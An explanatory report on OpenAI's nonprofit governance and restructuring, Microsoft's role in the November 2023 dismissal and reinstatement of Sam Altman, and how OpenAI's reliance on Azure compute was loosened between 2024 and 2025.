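# OpenAI's move from one compute supplier to many, and what it does to outside pressure on its board

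## How OpenAI is governed and why its compute supplier matters

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015, and a charity still controls it. The charity's directors choose the directors of the business, and their duty is to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The business needs a lot of computing power, or "compute", and until 2024 it bought all of it through Microsoft, which was also its largest investor. By late 2026 it also had large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and others.

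A supplier that can cut off a company's compute has some influence over the company's leaders, regardless of the bylaws. Using several suppliers might free OpenAI's nonprofit directors from that influence, or might give them more suppliers to keep happy. Which happens depends largely on who can appoint, remove, block or refuse whom.

### The nonprofit and the business beneath it

OpenAI's founding certificate, filed in Delaware in December 2015, created a non-stock corporation, which has no shares and so no shareholders to vote the directors out. Under the bylaws of January 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. From here on, "the board" means the nonprofit's directors.

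OpenAI's for-profit arm dates from 2019. Its investors bought a claim on profits up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that cap was to go to the nonprofit. The fullest public account of the arrangement is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, set the strategy and ran the business day to day. Investors could vote only on the usual protections for financial investors. The board therefore needed nobody's permission to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the news surprised investors (Fortune, 2023).

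In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI removed the profit caps, and investors now own ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

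The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of share, Class N, that only it holds, not through its 26% stake. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. The board can also remove directors, and only it can decide to give the shares up. Delaware's attorney general, who by law represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, obtained matching commitments (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

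The two agreements preserve most on safety. When a safety or security question comes up, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission and may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can demand precautions up to halting the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. On other matters the Foundation has a short list of vetoes. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to

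- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or (outside acquisitions) create other stock that votes on directors;
- alter its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

That list does not include buying compute, so OpenAI Group can commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data-centre capacity without the Foundation's formal approval, unless the contract raises a safety question or the unpublished documents behind the memorandum require it.

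Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several outside advocates who had opposed the change, cites a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. This would be hard to do against the Foundation's wishes. Assuming one vote per share and the stakes of October 2025, it would take about 67 of the 74 percentage points that the Foundation does not own. Microsoft could not remove a director alone, but its support would be necessary because the remaining shareholders together held only 47 points. New share issues change these numbers.

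The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same members. In October 2025 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the Group board. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In July 2026 the Foundation added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The company was then considering a stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The second Foundation-only director, Paul Christiano, joined in September. He researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend), and the Foundation also put him on the safety committee.

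### What compute is, and why it is hard to replace

Compute here means the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. The Competition and Markets Authority explains that the models and their training data are too large for ordinary processors, so developers network large numbers of AI accelerator chips to calculate in parallel.

OpenAI needs these chips both to train its models and to run them. Training a new model occupies a big cluster of chips for weeks or months. Running the models uses chips for every ChatGPT answer and for every request that another company's software sends through the API, the interface for calling OpenAI's models. Losing the supply would therefore stop both research and sales.

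A trained model is a set of files that is easy to copy to another firm's data centre, but it is hard to find a data centre with enough free accelerators. Few firms have them, and the same regulator had provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held strong positions in this kind of computing. An order of OpenAI's size usually requires a new data centre, and the builder needs land, a power connection and a place in the queue for chips. Engineers must then get tens of thousands of chips to work as one machine and adapt the software to it. The whole process takes months if a suitable building already exists and years if one has to be built.

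A supplier is pivotal if its withdrawal alone would leave OpenAI without enough compute to operate. Microsoft was pivotal in 2023 because its contract barred OpenAI from buying compute from anyone else.

### The Microsoft partnership as it stood in 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to Quartz's coverage of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial that Microsoft had charged OpenAI less for computing early on and expected promotional benefits in exchange. Another Microsoft witness put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion.

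The 2023 contract was to run for about eight years, to 2030. The Competition and Markets Authority sets out its main terms. Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy them. OpenAI also had to get all its other compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and host all its models and services there. Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions that included AGI, while OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. Microsoft could therefore build OpenAI's models into its own products and sell them to its own customers, even in competition with OpenAI. Each company paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology.

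Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right.

British merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company, which can be as little as the power to block some proposals, from "de facto control", the power to determine what the company does. Microsoft acknowledged to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. In March 2025 the regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence but not de facto control. It looked at three sources of influence: money and governance rights, compute, and intellectual property. Of these, the formal governance rights were the weakest.

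OpenAI's account of Microsoft's influence changed. In December 2023 it submitted that Microsoft had neither influence nor control in the legal sense. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" (redacted in the published decision) and giving examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. Both statements suited OpenAI at the time, since the first might have ended a merger inquiry and the second came while OpenAI was seeking more independence from Microsoft. But the internal documents the regulator read fit the later account better.

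### Five ways to press a board

Leverage is the ability to change a decision by threatening a loss that the other side cannot easily avoid. A firm outside OpenAI has five main ways to exert leverage over its board: cutting or delaying supply, withholding new money, refusing a consent that a contract requires, hiring away its staff, and suing. Later sections assess which of these each supplier could use.

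Delay is a more plausible threat than a cut-off. A supplier that breaks its contract loses revenue and invites a lawsuit, but one that is slow to offer the next data centre may break no promise. OpenAI's needs grow so fast that a delay can hurt it nearly as much as a cut-off. The Competition and Markets Authority still thought Microsoft's control of compute gave it a means of "significant pressure" after the two companies had begun to loosen their exclusivity.

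Investors can put pressure on the board by attaching conditions and deadlines to their money. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to finish its restructuring by the end of 2025, and a round in late 2024 had set a limit of two years, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The 2024 round raised $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert, according to The Fletcher School. The board still had the legal authority to decide whether to restructure, but the investors' terms attached a financial penalty to refusing.

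A consent right is a contractual power to block a transaction by refusing approval. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the Competition and Markets Authority, which describes the case, does not publish the reason. It also describes Apple's proposal to put ChatGPT features into its devices. That proposal went ahead, apparently without objection from Microsoft, so a firm with a consent right need not always use it. The right gives its holder the most leverage when the other side badly wants something. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's support for the restructuring was part of the same agreement in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

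Very few firms can put pressure on OpenAI's board by offering to hire its staff. Employees can leave whenever they like, but researchers who want to keep building large models need an employer with enough compute. Microsoft, unlike a bank, could offer that in November 2023, when it publicly promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

A supplier can sue OpenAI for money it is owed, and an investor can sue the directors. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that some investors considered suing the directors in November 2023. Their case would have been weak because the directors ran a charity and owed their duties to its mission. Investors now own stock in a Delaware corporation, whose directors do owe duties to stockholders, so the threat of a lawsuit is more serious for ordinary business decisions. On safety questions, the directors have a good defence because the rules allow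 them to consider only the mission.

That rule bars a director from keeping a model on sale to protect the share price, but it is a weaker defense against threats to the compute supply. A director could argue in good faith that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without compute, and give in to a supplier for that reason.

### Strength against suppliers, and the board's freedom to overrule management

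OpenAI can be in a strong position against its suppliers without its board being free to overrule management, or the reverse. Its position against suppliers depends on the company's alternatives, while the board's freedom depends on the eight to a dozen people who sit on it. Suppose OpenAI had ten interchangeable suppliers and a board that never refused its chief executive anything. Each new contract would strengthen the managers who negotiate with the suppliers without making the board any freer to overrule them.

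Critics doubt that OpenAI's nonprofit board really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as people who "largely defer to Altman". The board also oversees an endowment tied to the company's value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so whatever costs the company money also shrinks the charity's endowment.

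Weissman's claim is now too strong. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. But Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, found no sign that the Foundation had its own staff for overseeing the business. Part-time directors without staff depend on management for most of what they know. Kolter's examples also didn't involve a supplier that stood to lose from a delay.

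Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Since then it has taken two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor and Musk's expert witness, summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The higher fraction matters less than it appears to, because with the directors of October 2025 it meant four votes out of six, while a majority of the Foundation's board would have been five out of eight. The larger change is that Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors with no seat at OpenAI Group, have no vote on the chief executive. If the Foundation's board wanted Altman out and the directors of OpenAI Group did not, it would first have to replace enough of those directors, most of whom are its own members.

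## November 2023: how Microsoft's position shaped the board's retreat

OpenAI's board has dismissed its chief executive once, when it removed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were losing their seats. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but it supplied all of OpenAI's compute, and during those five days it offered a job to every OpenAI employee.

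The episode is well documented because a regulator and then a plaintiff obtained the companies' internal papers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its inquiry three weeks after Altman's dismissal, in part because Microsoft might have helped to secure his return. Elon Musk's lawsuit then made text messages and sworn testimony public in 2026. No court has ruled on what this evidence proves about Microsoft, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not reach the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its finding (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

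### The dismissal, 17 and 18 November

The board had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He and the independent directors then voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site that reported on Sutskever's testimony. They also removed Brockman from the board.

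The directors did not consult Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the lawsuit's documents, reports that Mira Murati called Satya Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the board had picked her as interim chief executive. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave no details. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned that day.

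In his first public response, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella committed Microsoft to the partnership and to the new leadership under Murati. He also pointed out that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" for its own products.

In private, Microsoft was already preparing an alternative. Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested equity staff would leave behind. Nadella confirmed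 the figure in his deposition.

### The job offer and the return, 19 to 29 November

On Sunday the directors negotiated with Altman about his return but decided against it and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and promised them the resources they needed. In the same post he said he looked forward to working with Shear.

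On Monday 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public petition threatening to resign and go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then stepped down. Nadella meanwhile signalled that Microsoft would want a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). At 6:31 on Tuesday morning Scott posted that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join the new lab.

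The staff named Microsoft as their destination a day before Microsoft publicly promised to take all of them. They were already counting on being hired, probably because of Nadella's announcement about Altman and his colleagues, and Scott's post confirmed it.

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. However, Altman returned without a board seat and faced an internal investigation into his conduct, as Meyer (2023) noted the next day in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

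The changes took effect on 29 November. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, press reports that week said neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have a seat on the larger board OpenAI was planning. But in December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Microsoft's say over the new directors

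While the deal was taking shape on Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask what they thought of possible directors. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no", according to the thread GeekWire published after the court released the names. Another possible director was Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years. GeekWire reported from the courtroom that Nadella testified he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

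*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) described these objections as vetoes. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a for-profit giant was "essentially choosing" the nonprofit's directors.

The messages support a weaker claim. Scott had suggested Gordon, so when Nadella rejected him, he was turning down an idea from inside Microsoft. Summers got his seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his views. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, none of whom joined the board at first. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations, he answered, "None." Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed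 their successors.

Greene is the harder case because Microsoft opposed her on commercial grounds and she did not get a seat, though GeekWire does not report that the directors would otherwise have chosen her. Microsoft's suggestions also had some effect later. Nadella had proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board after the crisis and was still on it in May 2026.

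Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in AI safety. He said he had not thought safety was the problem. He considered the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to keep it from blowing up. A large investor could reasonably want that, but it isn't obviously what a charity with OpenAI's mission should look for first. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, but it had a say because Altman, who was negotiating his own return, wanted its approval. When he proposed the final three names, he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it".

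### The regulator's finding and Toner's testimony

In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November events. It found that Microsoft had played no part in Altman's dismissal, which was unrelated to the partnership. Afterwards Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition themselves. Microsoft had a say in choosing the new directors only through Altman, after the board had agreed in principle to take him back, and the authority judged its influence "not decisive".

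The authority also found that Microsoft had supported Altman's return by hiring him and offering to employ the staff, and that without this support he might not have got his job back. This finding is consistent with describing Microsoft as only an influence, because the authority was testing for de facto control, and a company without such control can still put enough pressure on a board to make it give way.

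The lack of direct contact also matters less than it seems, because Nadella and Scott made their offers on social media, where the directors could see them.

Toner testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" [the directors] about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams's report. She said the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave together, which gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. Her account is compatible with the authority's, because the threat itself came from the employees.

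Nadella, however, testified that he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to leave en masse, which would have been very bad for both companies. He did not want them to start a separate company, and he did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been to lose them to competitors. He may well have meant all of this, but even an offer intended as a safety net could weaken the directors' position, because it removed much of the risk that might have kept staff from resigning.

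### Whether Microsoft threatened to cut off compute

Microsoft had a blunter option. On the Sunday morning, Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, pointed out that Nadella could threaten to shut off OpenAI's computing power and withhold its next instalment of cash. OpenAI had no other compute supplier. It might have had a good case in court, but the damage would have come before the case was heard. Kahn did not report that Nadella had made this threat.

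No evidence has emerged that Microsoft threatened OpenAI's supply of compute. Its public statements of 17, 19 and 21 November all promised to continue the partnership. The Competition and Markets Authority, which had seen both companies' internal documents, listed the hiring of Altman and the offer to his staff as the ways Microsoft supported him, and reported no threat to supply. Musk's lawyers had good reason to show the jury any such threat they found, but GeekWire's long account of the exhibits they chose to support his claims mentions none.

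This doesn't rule out a threat made by phone, and the authority blacked out many passages of its decision, including much of what it wrote about compute. But a threat could have swayed the directors only if it reached them, and Toner's reported explanation of their retreat was about jobs.

Microsoft could also have pressed the board by delaying payment. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported on 18 November that Microsoft had wired only a small part of the sum it had pledged that January. He wrote that a significant portion of the funding was cloud computing instead of cash, and that Microsoft was providing it in stages. His sources were unnamed, and both companies declined to comment. Kahn repeated the report without adding a source. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, an analysis for the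 chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that most of the investment was in computing credits, but did not say how they knew. The claim is plausible, but the public sourcing is thin.

If this is right, OpenAI was in a much weaker position than a company with $10 billion in the bank. It could spend the credits only at Microsoft, so a break with Microsoft would have meant losing funding and computing capacity at once. Its revenue had reportedly grown to about $80 million a month, but it had lost $540 million in 2022, and Kahn could not tell whether it would survive without Microsoft's money.

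The directors could have worked this out without anyone threatening them, but it does not seem to have been enough to move them. Reports about the unpaid money and the possible cut-off were public by Sunday morning, yet later that day the board turned Altman down and hired Shear. It gave way only after Nadella's announcement that night and the petition on Monday.

Microsoft also had good reasons not to cut off OpenAI's computing supply. It had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub, and Nadella testified that it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Its licence would have let it keep running the existing models after a break, but it would have lost access to future ones. Cutting supply might also have broken its contract. Offering jobs to OpenAI's employees carried less risk, because it cost little unless people accepted, and Microsoft could keep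 serving OpenAI in the meantime. In court, Nadella described the offer as a favour to the directors, saying that he had wanted to help them "get control of their own employees".

Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have stopped its work whether or not its staff cared about Altman, whereas Microsoft's job offer was powerful only because so many of them were willing to leave.

### How compute and the licence made the offer believable

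OpenAI's researchers wanted to continue the work they were already doing, and Microsoft had most of what they needed for it.

Microsoft had the chips to equip a competing in-house team of former OpenAI staff. Patel and Nishball estimated that it was buying more than 400,000 AI chips (GPUs) for 2024. One planned site in Arizona, meant for OpenAI's next training runs, would have more than 75,000 of them by the middle of that year. They also believed that Microsoft had been on course to give OpenAI much more capacity than the contract required. If so, Microsoft could have moved the surplus to the new team and still met its obligations to OpenAI.

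Patel and Nishball wrote that Microsoft also had full legal rights to GPT-4's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Altman and Brockman had considered founding a start-up, but it would have had to rebuild GPT-4 first and would have struggled to find enough compute for a successor. Patel and Nishball estimated that delay at more than a year.

Patel and Nishball were less sure about the training data and the code. Both were on Microsoft's servers, but it was unclear whether a new team could legally use them. If it could, the researchers would carry on almost where they had stopped; otherwise, they might lose four to six months. These estimates are rough because Patel and Nishball made them over a few days, mistakenly believing that the staff were already on their way to Microsoft. The comparison between Microsoft and a start-up is more reliable than either estimate,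 because a start-up would have begun with neither the chips nor the weights.

Pay was the other obstacle. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their stakes to investors at an $86 billion valuation, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Patel and Nishball estimated that key people's stakes were worth $10 million or more. Microsoft planned to compensate the staff for what they stood to lose, and had calculated a figure of $25 billion for that purpose.

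Others could have matched parts of Microsoft's job offer. An investment fund could have replaced the lost equity, and Google could have offered pay and chips, but Google had no licence to GPT-4. Microsoft could hire the whole team and let it keep working on the models it had built. A second compute supplier would have reduced the danger to OpenAI in 2023 if Microsoft had cut off its compute, but it would have done little to weaken the job offer, which depended on Microsoft's chips and licence.

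### Whether the staff's loyalty would have been enough

Some evidence suggests the board would have lost anyway. Scott told colleagues in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court cases, has an email from Scott about the reasons for the dismissal, sent at 7:31 on Sunday morning. If this is the same message, as it probably is, employees were talking about leaving some 16 hours before Nadella announced that anyone was joining Microsoft. Patel and Nishball write that most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman on Saturday night.

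On this reading, the directors' real problem was that they had dismissed a popular chief executive and could not explain why. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's book, says that they failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that he should go. Within a day, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. The staff also had money at stake, because investors in the planned share sale were threatening to pull out. Sutskever testified that he changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He would have had reason to fear that even if Microsoft had stayed silent.

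The timing counts against this reading, though not conclusively. The directors had faced two days of resignations and public protest before Sunday night, and they still chose Shear. They gave in within two days of the Microsoft announcement. But the petition came in those same two days and turned scattered protest into a joint ultimatum. The staff might have written one without Microsoft, but they would have had to threaten to resign without naming an employer to go to.

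Four directors remained after the dismissal, so bringing Altman back took three votes. Sutskever changed his mind, but at least two of Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had to change theirs as well. Of those three, only Toner's testimony on the point has been widely reported, and she said that Microsoft's offer affected the decision. She had some reason to prefer that explanation, since it puts less of the blame on the board's handling of the dismissal. Nadella, whose company was a defendant, had a reason to play the offer down. Even so, Toner was describing her own reasoning, and the sequence of events fits what she said.

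Nobody can establish how many employees would have left if Microsoft had not offered them jobs. Some certainly would have, because Brockman and Pachocki had already resigned on the Friday with no new employer to go to. But without the offer, employees would probably have left more slowly and gone to several places, including competitors and a start-up with no chips, and the directors might have judged that they could keep enough people to go on. Microsoft's offer made it possible for nearly everyone to leave at once and work together again, and the employees who signed the petition on Monday could name Microsoft as their next employer.

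## How Azure exclusivity was loosened, June 2024 to October 2025

In November 2023 OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft. The two companies loosened that rule in June 2024 and again in January 2025, and in October 2025 they removed its remaining limits on new capacity. OpenAI was also trying to restructure during this period and needed Microsoft's approval, which became valuable just as Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute was weakening.

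### June 2024: Oracle's chips, reached through Azure

On 11 June 2024 Oracle (2024) announced that it would provide extra capacity for OpenAI by extending Microsoft's Azure AI platform to its cloud. OpenAI could use chips in Oracle's data centres, but only through Microsoft's platform. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the deal at $10 billion and describes it as an exception Microsoft agreed to make to the partnership.

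OpenAI soon said it would use Oracle for inference (running finished models to answer requests) and for "other needs". It would still do all pre-training of its most advanced models, in which they learn from a huge body of data, on the supercomputers it had built with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle cloud*. Inference is easier to move because each request is a small, separate job.

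Both companies had reason to want the extra chips. The Competition and Markets Authority records that OpenAI's demand for compute grew rapidly during the partnership. GeekWire reported that Nadella later testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams to OpenAI.

The Oracle deal gave OpenAI more chips but did little to improve its bargaining position. The deal had required Microsoft's agreement, and so would any further exception to Azure exclusivity.

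### January 2025: from exclusivity to first refusal

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI had made "a new, large Azure commitment" and that Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal. OpenAI now had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply new capacity, but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build capacity with others, primarily for research and training. That approval allowed OpenAI to proceed with Stargate, the data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle that it announced the same day.

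OpenAI and Google had discussed a cloud deal for months but could not sign it while Microsoft's exclusivity lasted, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Google's Cloud Service for Extra Computing Capacity*. The Reuters text, carried by China Daily (2025), attributes the point about exclusivity to a single source. The two companies completed the deal in May 2025. By then OpenAI had also signed contracts worth billions of dollars with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

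The January terms reversed the division of June 2024. Training, which previously had to stay on Microsoft's machines, was now the main work that OpenAI could take elsewhere. The API had to stay on Azure, so a business that wanted to build OpenAI's models into its own software still had to use a service running on Azure, whichever cloud it used for everything else.

A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it can still deter other suppliers, because a rival may spend months finding land and power for a data centre and then lose the order to Microsoft. The strength of this deterrent depended on details such as how long Microsoft had to decide and whether it had to match a rival's price. The Competition and Markets Authority's published decision leaves out the procedure.

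Microsoft and OpenAI had settled at least the outline of these changes well before they announced them. The authority cites submissions the companies made in mid-October 2024, while it was still investigating their partnership, as its source for the new Azure commitment, the right of first refusal and the training capacity.

### Why Microsoft let other suppliers in

Nadella says loosening Azure's exclusivity was his choice. Asked about it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company". In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (Stratechery, 2026), he called the refusal to build a cloud business around a single model company "the fundamental decision".

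He gave several reasons. Microsoft had been increasing OpenAI's training capacity roughly tenfold every 18 months, and he expected OpenAI eventually to build much of its own. Chips also improve so quickly that a company that builds all its capacity at once is stuck with one generation of them. Microsoft makes much of its cloud profit on the databases, storage and other services that business customers buy along with computing, while a large AI lab mostly rents just the machines.

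Nadella had an interest in describing the change as a strategy, because one of the podcast's interviewers, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, had just suggested to him that Microsoft had created a competitor in Oracle by turning the business down. But Microsoft had begun to hold back before it gave up exclusivity, which suggests that it was not determined to remain OpenAI's only supplier. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) estimates that at its peak Microsoft held more than 60% of the data-centre capacity that the largest cloud companies had leased in advance. Microsoft then froze new leasing after the second quarter of 2024. It dropped preliminary agreements for several gigawatts (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) and paused more than 3.5 gigawatts that would have opened by 2028.

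The sums involved also make Nadella's account plausible. GeekWire reported at the time that Microsoft's capital budget for the fiscal year was about $80 billion, while Stargate's backers planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI would have accounted for close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years if Microsoft had taken all its contracts. They also put Oracle's return on the capital it invests in AI at about 20%, compared with 35–40% for Microsoft as a whole. But they find that the return on Microsoft's own AI business is little higher than Oracle's once they exclude Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

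In the same analysis, Ontiveros and colleagues also blame Microsoft's slow construction. Microsoft had broken ground in Wisconsin on a huge site for OpenAI, but after more than two years the first phase was still not running. Oracle broke ground on its site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and had it working in September 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had to look elsewhere. They also think Microsoft misjudged demand, since by late 2025 it was renting chips from smaller cloud companies at lower margins than it could have earned in its own buildings. These are an outside firm's estimates, but the difference in construction speed is large enough to matter even if some of the figures are off.

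The companies may also have changed their terms partly in response to the British inquiry, a possibility raised in *Open and shut?*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Macfarlanes. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the announcement, Microsoft told the authority that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". In March the authority cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft when it decided that it had no jurisdiction over the partnership. That benefit gives Microsoft a motive for changing the terms, but it does not explain why Microsoft had stopped leasing new sites the summer before.

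The terms suggest that cost was the main reason Microsoft loosened exclusivity. Microsoft no longer had to keep up with OpenAI's demand, which would have taken enormous capital. It kept its licence, its share of revenue and the API, which brought customers to Azure. Its right of first refusal let it take the orders it wanted without obliging it to build anything. OpenAI pressed for more freedom, but the size of its orders was probably its most effective pressure, because Microsoft had to either pay for the capacity or let another company supply it.

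### The regulator's findings on compute

The Competition and Markets Authority issued its decision on 5 March 2025, six weeks after the January changes. It found that control of compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI", which might weaken OpenAI's incentives to act independently. The January changes had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft and so might reduce that pressure. But they had "important limitations", and the authority concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

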